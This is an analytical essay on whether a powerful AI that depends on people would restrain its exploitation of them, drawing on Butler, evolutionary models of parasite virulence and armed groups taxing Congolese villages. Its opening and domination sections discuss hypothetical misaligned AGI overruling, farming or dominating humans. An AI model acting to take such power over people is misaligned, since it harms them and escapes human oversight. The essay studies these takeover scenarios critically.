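# Would an AI That Needs People Exploit Them Less?

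## The argument and the conditions it needs

The restraint argument is the claim that a dominant party limits what it takes from a weaker one because it needs the weaker one to keep going. For example, a dairy farmer feeds the cows, and a landlord who wants rent next year leaves the tenant enough seed to plant. Some writers apply this reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI). They suggest that an AI powerful enough to overrule people would still treat them tolerably for as long as it depended on their work, purchases or output. Self-interest is supposed to be enough, so nobody would have to make the AI kind or teach it human values.

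The English writer Samuel Butler made this argument in 1863 in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, reprinted in the collection *Canterbury Pieces*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was advancing far faster than animals or plants, and he expected man to become to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". People generally treat their animals with great kindness, he wrote, and "it is reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", since machines depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. Machines would need people to build, feed, repair and scrap them. To show how deep such dependence runs, Butler imagined Great Britain suddenly losing all its foreign trade and every animal except man. The loss of life would be terrible, he argued, and machines without people would fare as badly or worse.

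The letter is partly a joke, but Butler put two serious qualifications into it. He limited the dependence to the time before the machines develop "reproductive organs", and he noticed that people had every reason to bring that day closer, since machinery was already making machinery. Today this would be called self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that, with their machines and supply chains, could maintain and copy themselves without people. Butler predicted that the machines would be kind, but he still called for every machine to be destroyed, so good treatment evidently did not settle the matter for him. Nine years later, in his satirical novel *Erewhon*, a speaker attacks the hope of kindly machines and complains that too many people seem inclined to "acquiesce in so dishonourable a future".

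A recent version of the argument uses bees instead of horses. Brennan-Marquez wrote *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* for an AI contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, with goals that diverge from those of its makers. Brennan-Marquez imagines learned bees in 10,000 BC who warn that humans may one day wipe bees out, and argues that they overestimate a real risk. Humans could exterminate bees but have no reason to, because bees pollinate crops and would be hard to replace. An AGI might likewise find people worth keeping, or even farming. Brennan-Marquez doubts that farming would be a catastrophe, citing Bengal cats, which domestication freed from the constant search for food.

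Mutual benefit is only one of the outcomes in the essay. People and jellyfish mostly avoid each other, and people ignore plankton entirely. Brennan-Marquez thinks our relationship with plankton is the likeliest guide to how an AGI would relate to us. This is a problem for anyone who bases the restraint argument on bees, because a party that is indifferent to people does not need them and so lacks that reason to hold back.

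Brennan-Marquez also argues that greater ability in an AI gives no reason to think disaster more likely, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as extermination. This seems too quick, since greater ability also makes it easier to do without people. Farmers with a cheap mechanical pollinator would have less reason to look after bees, and an AI that outperformed people at every task would likewise have less reason to look after people. Even beekeepers, who have an active interest in keeping bees alive, breed them to suit human purposes, truck the hives about, take the honey and leave syrup in its place, and kill queens that perform badly.

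### Six conditions

In this report, the "taker" is the stronger party in any such relationship, whether it is a parasite, an armed group, a company or an AI. The taker's need protects the weaker party only if six conditions hold. Butler and Brennan-Marquez assume most of them without saying so.

1. The taker needs something that people supply.
2. Taking more now shrinks what people supply later.
3. The taker values that later supply enough to give up some gain now.
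4. No rival takes it first.
5. The taker cannot cheaply replace the people it uses up.
6. What the taker leaves is enough for people's interests.

If any of the first five conditions is false, the taker has little reason to hold back. If only the sixth is false, the taker holds back but people still fare badly.

Conditions 1 and 5 are easy to confuse, but horses show the difference. Condition 1 is about people as a class, and how much the taker would lose if they all stopped taking part (its dependence). Condition 5 is about the particular people at risk, and how easily another person, group or machine could replace them (their replaceability). A Victorian coach owner who could not run a business without horses might still work one to death if the next was cheap. Engines later ended the need for horses as a class. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) responds to the many readers who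 raised this history against Tabarrok's claim that AGI would not make human labour worthless. They objected that horses must have kept some comparative advantage over engines, yet their population still collapsed. (Comparative advantage is the economist David Ricardo's idea that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, if each does the work that makes it give up the least other work.) The horse, Butler's own example of a creature that its masters treat kindly, kept that position for only about as long as people needed its work.

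Condition 2 can fail in a way that is easy to overlook. People who have no way to produce less may go on supplying almost as much under heavy taking as under light taking. Condition 3 concerns patience, the weight that the taker gives to future gains relative to present ones. Economists write it as a discount factor between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means that a gain next year counts for nine tenths of the same gain today.

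Rivals matter because when one taker spares people, another may exploit them instead. The best-known case where condition 4 holds is the economist Mancur Olson's settled bandit, who taxes a territory moderately because nobody else can raid it. But the condition can fail even without any raiding. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) begins with Butler's sentence about kindness and puts it into a model of natural selection. No AI in the model plans anything. Lineages of AI systems, each with its own shared software and infrastructure, spread or dwindle according to how fast they copy themselves, and helping people slows a lineage's copying. If the help makes humanity larger and richer, every lineage benefits, including those that gave nothing, and the helpful ones lose ground. Helping gives a lineage an advantage only if people direct their support, such as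 repairs after a breakdown, towards the lineages that helped them. So condition 4 has to cover rivals who benefit from another's restraint as well as rivals who raid.

### How much a taker leaves

Even when the taker does hold back, it may not hold back by much. A one-period model makes this concrete. Suppose that people would produce 100 units if nobody took anything, and let *t* be the extraction rate, the share of output that the taker keeps. Output falls as *t* rises:

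output = 100(1 − *t*)^*e*

The exponent *e* measures how strongly people cut their output when they keep less of it. It is a rough gauge of exit, the ability to leave or stop producing without too much hardship. With *e* = 1, halving the share people keep halves output. With *e* = 0.25, the same change lowers output by only about 16%.

The taker collects *t* × 100(1 − *t*)^*e*. Raising *t* slightly gives it a larger share of a smaller total. The gain from the larger share is proportional to (1 − *t*)^*e*, and the loss from the smaller total is proportional to *et*(1 − *t*)^(*e* − 1). The gain and loss are equal when 1 − *t* = *et*, so the taker's best rate is *t* = 1/(1 + *e*).

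| *e* | Taker's best rate | Output | Taker gets | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 41.0 | 8.2 | 32.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 66.9 | 53.5 | 13.4 |

The taker shows restraint in every row, in the sense that it would lose by taking more. The less people can cut their output, though, the more it takes. Nor do people who respond strongly come out whole. Under this formula they never keep more than about 37 of the original 100, however large *e* becomes, because so much goes unproduced. (The table overstates their loss somewhat, since people who produce less have time for other things.)

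People in this model react at once, so it leaves out patience and rivals. To include them, suppose the taker in the middle row can either collect 25 units every year, starting now, or seize 100 units once and get nothing afterwards. With discount factor *d*, the yearly income is worth 25/(1 − *d*), which is more than 100 only if *d* is above 0.75. A taker with a discount factor of 0.9 that runs a 20% risk each year of losing its position to a rival should value next year's income at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of this year's. That is below 0.75, so it does better to seize everything. The same can happen when people are easy to replace. If the taker can ruin one group each year and use *k* units to bring in another, it clears 100 − *k* a year, which is more than 25 whenever *k* is below 75.

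In the bottom row of the table, the taker can collect 53.5 units every year, so it needs a discount factor of only about 0.47 to prefer the steady income. A taker is therefore most reliably willing to sustain the people who can hardly resist it, and it also leaves these people with the least.

### When what is left is enough

Condition 6 depends on what people's interests are, and it can be judged by at least three standards: survival, welfare compared with a baseline, and freedom from another's arbitrary power.

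An AI that exploits people may need them, but that need does not guarantee even their survival. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that people may still have useful work to do beside an AI, but that the theory of comparative advantage does not guarantee that their wages will stay above subsistence. Lo and Zhao reach a similar result in a different way. Suppose that an AI lineage breaks down in 2% of its cycles of training and deployment, that helping people uses 10% of its resources, and that repair is the only support people give in return. Selection then favours helpful behaviour at most 20% of the time, which may not be enough for people to survive. This limit applies even if the lineage cannot repair itself and people never reward the wrong lineage.

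However, the same model partly supports Butler. If AI needs people to recover from breakdowns, the human population never dies out, because a shrinking population can no longer keep the AI running, so the AI does less harm. That protection can disappear once AI can repair itself.

Few people would settle for survival alone, and the usual complaint against a taker is that it exploits others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. Harmful exploitation leaves the victim worse off than before, and worse off than they were entitled to be. But the philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out that exploitation can also benefit both sides. Suppose a hiker is lost in the desert and the only person with water to sell wants $1,000 a bottle. The seller is exploiting the hiker's plight, but the hiker still gains from the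 sale because the water may save their life. *Exploitation* also gives the example of a worker who adds $10 an hour to the employer's income, needs $2 an hour to subsist, and has no other options. A wage of $3 leaves the worker $1 ahead and the employer $7 ahead.

Whether the hiker has gained or lost depends on the baseline, the situation we compare the outcome with. The hiker is better off than with no sale but worse off than with a sale on fair terms. The same goes for the people in the middle row of the table, who keep 25 units. If they could produce 100 in peace by themselves, the taker has left them 75 units worse off. If they could produce only 10 without the taker's tools and protection, they are 15 units better off, though the taker may still be exploiting them. We can't use standard trade theory to decide how much of the gain they should get because, as Econlib's *AI and Comparative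 Advantage* notes, it implies that two parties benefit from trade but not how they divide the benefit.

A strong enough taker can also change the baseline. In Ricardo's theory, England and Portugal trade freely, and either could make everything for itself instead. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* describes a thought experiment in which a dictator of England has conquered Portugal and tells everyone there what to make. The dictator still has reason to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but the Portuguese must obey or die. Almost any treatment counts as a benefit compared with death, so a useful baseline has to be one that the taker did not create by threat, such as people's lives before it arrived or the terms they could get from a fair partner.

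A generous taker can fail the standard of freedom more easily than any other. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that a person is dominated in a choice when another agent can interfere in it more or less at will, even if that agent never does. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker say anything at election time. The worker has latitude, but speaks only with the employer's permission. The Romans thought the same of a slave with an easygoing master. By Pettit's rough test, people have adequate security if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

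Taken too literally, this would make everyone a victim, since any few people could in principle gang up on any other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), republican theorists answer that a crowd dominates only if its members have already worked out how to act together, or are about to. An AI able to overrule people would count as dominating them even by this narrower test. It is less settled whether software can dominate at all. Pettit holds that only an agent, individual or collective, can dominate. The encyclopedia entry describes a possible case of domination without an agent, in which an algorithm sets warehouse workers' hours and workloads and they have no way to contest them. Pettit's opponent Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is inferiority to another natural person, and on that view people ruled by an AI would seem not to suffer this wrong.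 That looks like a weakness in the view, since they would have at least as much to fear as Pettit's worker.

Butler's well-kept horse survives and may be better off than it was in the wild, but it has no freedom of this kind. The restraint argument alone cannot show that people would have any, because it assumes a taker that could treat them worse but finds it unprofitable. If the taker's reasons change, so does the treatment. Dependence can still help if people control what the taker needs. Pettit accepts that pressures other than law, such as the prospect of ostracism, can be enough to stop the powerful from using certain powers. Workers who could all strike, and survive while doing so, would have that sort of check on a taker that needed them, whatever it wanted. If they could not strike, their only protection would be that the taker found it unprofitable to treat them worse.

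## Parasites and their hosts

For much of the twentieth century, biologists generally believed that parasites evolve to become harmless. A parasite that kills its host loses its food and shelter, so they reasoned that the mild parasites should win in the long run. On this view a deadly disease is a young one that has not settled down yet. Biologists call this the avirulence hypothesis, virulence being the harm that a parasite does to its host, and they usually credit it to the pathologist Theobald Smith, who wrote about it in 1904. (Smith's own theory was more complex than the usual summary, according to *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases*.)

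Some parasites have not become mild, although the restraint argument ought to apply well to them. A virus depends completely on its host, because it cannot copy itself without one. Yet Walther and Ewald (2004) point out in *Pathogen survival in the external environment and the evolution of virulence* that smallpox and tuberculosis have threatened human life throughout recorded history. These diseases had plenty of time to become mild, since bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic within months. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* reports that experiments have not confirmed any universal trend towards harmlessness.

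### Why selection stops short of harmlessness

The theory that replaced the old belief comes mainly from a 1982 paper by Roy Anderson and Robert May. A virus can't plan for the good of its kind, though the old belief treated parasites almost as if they could. Some strains leave more copies than others, and Lo and Zhao's lineages of AI systems spread or dwindle in the same way. If a strain that kills its host within a week infects five new hosts, and a gentler strain infects three, the deadlier strain takes over. According to *Death is overrated*, Anderson and May's central point is that selection favours the variants that do best for themselves, which may be ones that do a fair amount of harm.

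We can measure how well a strain does by the number of new infections that each case causes when hosts are plentiful:

new infections per case = *b* / (*a* + *u* + *r*)

Here *b* is the transmission rate, the number of new hosts that an infected host infects per day. The denominator adds up the rates at which an infection ends in each of three ways: the infection kills the host (*a*), the host dies of something else (*u*), or the host recovers (*r*). If these rates add up to 0.2 per day, an infection lasts five days on average.

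If each of these numbers could evolve separately, the best value of *a* would be zero, because a living host goes on infecting others, and Smith's followers would be right. Anderson and May argued that the numbers depend on each other. A strain that multiplies faster inside its host spreads more easily but does more damage, so it cannot become harmless without becoming less infectious. Faster multiplication may also lower *r* by making the infection harder for the host to clear.

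For example, suppose that transmission rises with the square root of *a*, so a strain must become four times as deadly to spread twice as fast. Suppose also that recovery and other causes of death together end infections at a fixed rate *m*. New infections per case are then proportional to √*a* / (*a* + *m*). A small increase in *a* raises transmission by a proportion 1/(2*a*) per unit of *a* and shortens the infection by a proportion 1/(*a* + *m*). The gain and loss are equal when *a* + *m* = 2*a*, so new infections per case peak when *a* = *m*. The infection then kills hosts as fast as everything else ends infections, so half of all infected hosts die of it.

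The following table sets *m* at 0.1 per day and the transmission rate at 2√*a*.

| Death rate from infection, *a* (per day) | Average length of infection (days) | Infected hosts killed | New infections per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 1% | 0.6 |
| 0.025 | 8 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 80% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 90% | 1.9 |

The winning strain is restrained, because a strain that killed faster would spread less. It still kills half its hosts. The nearly harmless strain in the top row causes fewer than one new infection per case, so it dies out even without competition.

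The winning strain's deadliness depends on how quickly the gains in transmission shrink as deadliness rises. If transmission rises with *a* to the power *k*, the same steps give a best *a* of *km*/(1 − *k*), and the share of infected hosts that die is *k*. With *k* = 0.8, the best strain kills four fifths of them. With *k* = 1, where twice the deadliness brings twice the transmission, there is no best value because a deadlier strain always does better. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* gives the same result in general terms, that a straight-line trade-off leads to maximum virulence and only a curve that flattens leads to an intermediate level.

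The rate *m* has the same role as patience in a human taker. If hosts are likely to die soon of something else, a strain gains little by keeping them alive. In the example, doubling *m* doubles the best *a*, so half the hosts still die of the infection, but in half the time.

### Rabbits and myxoma virus

The best-known test of these ideas began as pest control. In 1950, researchers released myxoma virus in Australia, hoping to get rid of the wild European rabbits that were ruining crops and pasture. The virus causes a harmless skin growth in its natural host, a South American rabbit called the tapeti, but it overwhelms the European rabbit's immune system. It killed an estimated 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, and within months it had killed tens of millions, perhaps far more.

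Within two years slightly milder strains had taken over, although people went on releasing the original one. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* (Kerr, Ghedin and colleagues, 2012) reports that these new strains still killed 90–99% of infected rabbits. For the next 30 years most strains killed 70–95%. The virus also became milder in Europe after a French landowner released a different South American strain there in 1952.

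The virus settled at a middle level of virulence because of how it spreads. Mosquitoes and fleas pick it up on their mouthparts from sores on a rabbit's skin, so a strain needs both a lot of virus in the skin and a rabbit that lives long enough for insects to bite it. The original strain killed in about 10 to 12 days, which left insects little time to pick it up. Very mild strains also spread poorly, because the rabbit's immune system quickly brought them under control.

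These death rates come from tests on laboratory rabbits, whose ancestors had never faced the virus. This let researchers separate changes in the virus from changes in the wild rabbits, which were also evolving. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) compiles 37 trials in which researchers infected wild Australian rabbits with known strains. By 1961 the original virus killed only 71% of rabbits from Ouyen, in the state of Victoria. Resistance rose quickly in the first decade, levelled off, and rose again around the time that European rabbit fleas, which researchers had introduced as extra carriers, became widespread.

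The virus then became more dangerous again. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, infected fully susceptible laboratory rabbits with five recent strains. Three killed every rabbit within 13 days, a fourth was nearly as lethal, and the fifth was much milder. Some strains from the 1990s had killed laboratory rabbits even faster than the 1950 virus. The recent strains kill in a new way, by causing the immune system to collapse so that bacteria invade the whole body. Kerr and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the strains' virulence grades directly with the old ones. They interpret the change as an arms race, in which a strain that would once have killed too fast can do well in rabbits tough enough to survive it for a while.

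The rabbits did gain something from the virus's restraint. In laboratory rabbits, the change from 99.8% deaths to 70–95% meant that between 50 and 300 infected animals in every thousand survived, where only two had before. But much of the wild rabbits' recovery came from their own resistance, and Cooke and colleagues found that their numbers rose and fell roughly as resistance would predict. Compared with the baseline of life before 1950, they were still doing terribly. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* gives estimates from the early 1990s that put the rabbit population at perhaps 5% of its earlier level in farming country and 25% in the drier rangelands. (Farmers also poisoned rabbits and destroyed their warrens, so the virus does not account for all of this.)

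### What the evidence supports

Myxoma fits the theory unusually well. In *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission*, Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues (2019) looked for support beyond myxoma. They went through more than 6,000 papers and found 29 with usable data on at least one of the four links the theory needs. For each study, they fitted a curve that could show whether one quantity rose with another and whether the rise flattened out.

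| Link | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faster multiplication goes with more harm | 14 | Supported, but no clear flattening |
| Faster multiplication goes with more transmission | 10 | Supported, but no clear flattening |
| More harm goes with more transmission | 9 | No clear relationship |
| More harm goes with slower recovery | 1 | Too little data to test |

These counts include studies that used rough substitutes, such as weight loss instead of deaths. Under stricter rules, only eight studies remained for the first row, four for the second and none for the third. Without one of those eight, a study of monarch butterflies, the link in the first row was no longer statistically significant.

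I think this is good evidence for only half of the theory. It supports the explanation of why parasites do harm at all, which is that multiplying faster increases both transmission and damage. The explanation of why they stop depends on the flattening, which the data are too noisy to show. Acevedo and colleagues do not conclude that the flattening is absent. Most of their estimates lean slightly in the expected direction, and transmission is hard to measure well. But citing parasites as proof that dependence produces restraint means relying on the less certain half of the theory.

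Anderson and May's theory is about competing strains that face the same trade-off, which a cold virus and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis do not. Leggett, Cornwallis and colleagues (2017), in *Growth rate, transmission mode and virulence in human pathogens*, compared 61 human pathogens and found that the slower-growing ones were more virulent, the opposite of what the theory seems to predict. This result is a good reason not to rank different diseases by the theory, but it is weak evidence about whether strains of one parasite evolve as Anderson and May expected.

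Experiments that change a parasite's circumstances are more useful here. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2015) reviews many of them, and the clearest results concern parasites that pass from parent to offspring. Such a parasite needs its host to survive and breed. Parasites evolved to do less harm when experimenters made them rely more on this route, and more harm when they had to rely more on spreading to unrelated hosts.

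Limited movement had a similar effect. In experiments with viruses that infect bacteria, strains became milder when they could reach only nearby hosts, because a strain that used those up could not reach others. In another experiment with such a virus, a deadly strain did best early in an epidemic, when uninfected bacteria were abundant, and a mild strain replaced it once most bacteria carried the virus. The mild strains won when hosts were hard to replace (condition 5). All these viruses depended completely on bacteria, so differences in dependence cannot explain why some strains were milder.

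Even where restraint works, it preserves only what the parasite uses. Jensen, Little and colleagues (2006), in *Empirical Support for Optimal Virulence in a Castrating Parasite*, studied a bacterium that sterilises water fleas and turns the resources they would have spent on offspring into its own spores. A parasite of this kind does best if it castrates the host early and kills it only later, because killing too soon yields little and the extra spores from waiting too long are hardly worth the delay. Until the parasite kills it, the water flea is alive but sterile, so it would meet the survival standard but hardly any other.

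### When several strains share a host

So far each host has carried a single strain, which gets the full benefit of keeping the host alive. If two strains infect the same animal and one multiplies slowly, the host lives longer, but the faster strain also uses the extra time and sends out most of the new infections. This breaks condition 4, that no rival takes the resource first. Both strains still need the host as much as a single strain would, but neither can keep it alive alone.

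A model by Gandon (1998), in *The curse of the pharaoh hypothesis*, makes the effect easy to see. Let *v* be the chance that the parasites in a host kill it before any of them can leave. A parasite that competes harder gets a larger share of the host's resources, but it also raises the risk of death for everyone inside. Selection then settles at

*v* = 1 − *R*

where *R* is the average relatedness of the parasites in a host. If they are all copies of one strain, *R* is 1 and they kill no hosts. If a host contains equal numbers of two unrelated strains, *R* is 1/2 and half the hosts die. With ten such strains, nine tenths die. Real parasites will not match these figures, because harm in this model brings no benefit except an advantage over rivals. But that makes the model useful, since it shows how much killing competition can cause by itself.

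Experiments support this. Cressler and colleagues describe mixed malaria infections in rodents in which the most virulent strain came to dominate. Water fleas that carried several strains of a bacterium suffered about as much harm as the worst strain would have caused alone. So a host gains little from a mild parasite if it also carries a virulent one.

Competition can also reverse the effect of a short future. Parasites usually evolve to be more virulent when their hosts die early from other causes, as the formula predicts. But when the biologists Dieter Ebert and Katrina Mangin kept replacing 80% of a host population, virulence fell. A later explanation is that the deaths left fewer hosts infected with several strains, and this loss of competition mattered more than the shorter future.

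### When a sick host is as useful as a healthy one

A cold virus spreads less if it makes its host very ill, because a person who stays in bed infects fewer people. A parasite carried by mosquitoes may still spread just as well, because mosquitoes can bite a patient in bed and carry it to others. The biologist Paul Ewald argued in 1983 that insect-borne parasites should therefore evolve to be more harmful, and found that insect-borne human diseases were more lethal than those that spread directly from person to person. Condition 2 requires that taking more now shrinks what the host supplies later. It fails when a parasite can take so much that the patient cannot stand up and still get as many new infections as before.

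Later work has made this less certain. Cressler and colleagues report that mathematical models do not support Ewald's prediction in general, because much depends on how transmission changes over the course of an illness. The evidence is also mixed, and studies of insect-borne plant parasites have found little sign of the basic trade-off. Myxoma virus also shows the limits of the idea. Insects carry it, so a rabbit too ill to move can still pass it on, but only while the rabbit is alive. Killing the host therefore still limited the virus's spread, and the virus became milder at first even though insects carried it.

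Vaccines can weaken condition 2 as well. Some vaccines keep a host alive without stopping it from spreading the infection, so a strain that would otherwise have killed its hosts too quickly to persist can keep spreading. Cressler and colleagues give the example of Marek's disease, a poultry virus that has become more virulent since farmers began vaccinating against it. Vaccinated chickens now spread strains that would probably have died out in unvaccinated flocks, and these strains still harm chickens that haven't been vaccinated.

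For some parasites, condition 2 is reversed. *Virulence Evolution* describes obligate killers, such as certain spore-forming parasites, that can pass to a new host only when the old one dies. They still gain if the host lives long enough to fill up with spores, but after that they gain nothing from its survival.

### When the parasite can wait

Some parasites can survive for a long time outside a host. Smallpox virus left on a dead patient's bedding, for example, can infect someone who handles the bedding weeks later. Ewald called this a "sit-and-wait" strategy. It weakens condition 5, because a parasite that can survive until the next host comes along loses little when one host dies.

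Walther and Ewald tested the idea on 16 pathogens of the human respiratory tract. They ranked the pathogens by the share of infected people each one killed, estimated mostly from figures that predated effective treatment, and by how long each survived in places such as dust, cloth and dried sputum. The two rankings matched closely, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match). Smallpox virus killed about 10% of the people it infected and could survive for more than six months in dried material from patients. Tuberculosis killed about 5%. The least durable pathogens usually lasted hours, or a day or two at most. One of them, rhinovirus, which causes colds, had no recorded deaths.

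The theory behind this pattern is less secure. In 1996 Sebastian Bonhoeffer, Richard Lenski and Dieter Ebert modelled the idea and found that durability doesn't affect the best level of virulence once the numbers of hosts and parasites have settled. This is because, if every strain can survive longer outside the host, *b* rises by the same factor for all of them. Doubling √*a* / (*a* + *m*) makes every strain spread better, but the best *a* is still *m*. In their model, durability favoured more harmful strains only while the numbers were still changing, as in an epidemic.

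This result has drawn two replies. Gandon kept the settled populations but let several strains infect one host. Durable parasites then reach more hosts that already carry another strain, which lowers relatedness and raises virulence, so the harm comes through condition 4 instead. Walther and Ewald object that both models leave out the main point of the sit-and-wait argument. Very ill people move about less, and others avoid them. This reduces transmission much more for a parasite that needs close contact than for one that can wait on a blanket, so durability does more than multiply every strain's transmission by the same amount.

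I find this objection convincing, but more recent evidence suggests that the smallpox pattern does not hold for all parasites. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* describes a later meta-analysis by Charlotte Rafaluk-Mohr, who could find only eight datasets that measured both virulence and survival outside the host in several strains. More virulent strains of bacteria and fungi may survive longer, while the opposite may be true of viruses. A wider list of 22 studies of parasites that spread through the environment showed no common pattern. One possible reason is that durability can come at the expense of virulence, so some parasites cannot easily both use up a host and survive outside it until they reach another. Cressler and colleagues describe a comparison of 16 viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli*, in which the most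 virulent viruses broke down fastest outside their hosts.

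## Armed groups that tax villages in eastern Congo

Unlike a virus, the leader of an armed group can foresee that a ruined village will pay no tax next year, so the restraint argument should apply more directly to armed groups than to parasites. Mancur Olson based a theory of government on this argument. Eastern Congo is one of the few places where researchers have tested his theory village by village, because armed groups there have taxed some villages and robbed others since the 1990s.

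### Roving and settled bandits

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) begins with a puzzle about China in the 1920s. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang stole continuously from the people in his territory, but he also used his army against bandits, including a roving band led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people there apparently preferred Feng to the bandits, even though the bandits would soon have moved on.

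A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit would take it. People who expect this produce little, which leaves little to steal. A bandit who can hold a territory and keep others out does better by taking a regular share, because people who keep the rest have a reason to work and save. He also gains by stopping anyone from killing or maiming his taxpayers. Olson compared him to a rancher who waters and guards his cattle, and rejected the usual comparison with a wolf.

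The settled bandit still sets the tax rate that raises the most money, as in the one-period extraction model described earlier. Olson also explains what the bandit will pay for. Suppose he takes a third of all income, and a road would raise his subjects' income by $300. He would gain $100, so he builds the road only if it costs less than that. He would not build it for $200, even though it would add more than that to total income. In general, a ruler who takes a share *t* of income keeps spending on such projects until the last dollar spent adds only 1/*t* dollars to total income. A ruler with a larger share therefore takes better care of the territory, but only because he takes more of what it produces. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1998, first published in 1996) develops the same theory mathematically.

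Olson contrasts this ruler, who loses only tax revenue when other people's incomes fall, with a governing majority that also earns its own living. Suppose a tax rate of one third raises the most money, and the majority earns a third of the country's income. At that rate, collecting one more dollar shrinks national income by three dollars. The autocrat loses a dollar of tax on the missing income and breaks even. The majority loses that dollar and another from its own earnings, so it would stop raising taxes at a lower rate.

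All of this depends on the ruler expecting to stay. Someone who expects to rule for one more year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the year's tax on it. Olson concludes that a ruler with no reason to care about the future becomes a roving bandit again, and that subjects have a selfish reason to wish the king a long life. Even a secure ruler has trouble reassuring people, because no court can hold him to his promises.

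### Coltan and gold

*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2018, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) examines what makes armed groups settle by comparing two minerals that people in eastern Congo dig by hand. A coltan miner produces about 20 kilograms of ore a day, which porters carry out in sacks past anyone who sets up a roadblock. A gold miner produces at most about ten grams a day, which is easy to hide.

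The prices of coltan and gold both jumped for reasons that had little to do with Congolese villages. In 2000 Sony's plans for the PlayStation 2, which used coltan, set off a rush that pushed the price from $90 to $590 a kilogram. It collapsed at the end of the year. Gold rose steeply after 2006 as investors looked for somewhere safe to put their money.

Official statistics were no help, so ten surveyors used people's memories to reconstruct the history of 239 villages and their 411 mines for each year back to 1995. They spent about a week in each village, where they trained local history specialists, privately interviewed six to eight randomly chosen households, and then spent a day with the specialists comparing the households' accounts with the specialists' own.

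The table shows how much the yearly chance of each event changed, in percentage points, when the world price of the local mineral rose to about 2.7 times its earlier level. "Unclear" marks estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Event | Coltan | Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Armed group settles at the mine | +7 | +5 (unclear) |
| Armed group taxes ore leaving the mine | +6 | −4 (unclear) |
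| Armed group settles in the village | +4 (unclear) | +12 |
| Armed group provides security in the village | +2 (unclear) | +15 |
| Someone attacks the mine or village | +20 | −6 (unclear) |

Armed groups settled where they could collect taxes. For coltan, this was at the mine, especially if traders could fly the ore out from a nearby airstrip. The groups could not find the miners' gold, so they taxed food markets instead, settling in the villages where miners' families spent their earnings. Being worth taxing also exposed the coltan areas to violence, as the last row shows, because groups fought over them before any could settle there.

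Armed groups also chose what to look after based on what they taxed. When the coltan price rose, they became less likely to run a court or a tax office in the villages near the mines, apparently because roadblocks paid better. They needed the miners' ore more, but this gave them no extra reason to govern the villages where the miners' families lived.

Whether people gained from a settled group depended on the group. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare with an index of cattle purchases, weddings (which are expensive) and the number of people moving in. The index was 0.24 standard deviations higher under militias from the area than with no settled group, and 0.32 higher under units of the Congolese army, which were running illegal protection rackets. It was no higher under armed groups from outside the area. Yet the outside groups provided security at the mines in 62% of the years they were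 there, the same share as the militias from the area.

All these groups lived off local production and most offered protection, but only some left people better off, which is awkward for the restraint argument. The study's model allows armed groups to care about the population to different degrees, and militias with local ties might care more. If that explains the difference, the benefit came from concern for the population, a motive the restraint argument was meant not to depend on. But this explanation is uncertain, because regional militias account for most of the militia effect, and households regarded them as legitimate in only 20% of cases, against 17% for the outside groups.

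### Driving the tax collectors out

A high mineral price gives an armed group more to protect, but it also attracts rivals who may cut its stay short. The coltan and gold results therefore cannot show whether expecting to stay longer restrains a group. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka, Sánchez de la Sierra and colleagues, 2024) tested this by studying a military campaign that, within months, ended one group's prospects of collecting taxes.

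From 2005 the FDLR, a mainly Rwandan Hutu rebel force, controlled most of Basile, a remote district in South Kivu province. It collected poll taxes in 94% of its villages and road tolls in 83%, and it ran its own courts. The average household paid it about $65 a year, perhaps 7–11% of income. Attacks in these villages were about half as common as elsewhere. During the same years the FDLR pillaged villages it did not control, so it was not generally averse to violence.

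In March 2009 the Congolese army and United Nations troops began a campaign called Kimia II. The government had agreed to it as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so events in Basile did not prompt it. The FDLR was heavily outnumbered and left its villages in Basile by December without a fight. Its fighters moved into the hilly forest nearby, and the army was spread too thinly to stop them from returning to raid.

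Before the campaign, the chance of an FDLR attack in these villages was about 7% a year. The campaign raised it by 24 percentage points for four or five years, and most of the additional attacks were pillage. One villager told the researchers that groups pillage when they do not control a village for long, because "there is nothing for them to save".

The sums support the villager. Taxes brought in about $17,900 a year from a typical village, or $1,490 a month, while a typical pillage yielded $5,465. A group that expected to go on collecting for more than 3.7 months did better to leave people's goods alone. After the campaign, the FDLR could not count on another month. (The calculation assumes that one pillage would have ended the taxes altogether. If villagers would have gone on paying something, the group needed a longer future than 3.7 months to make restraint worthwhile.)

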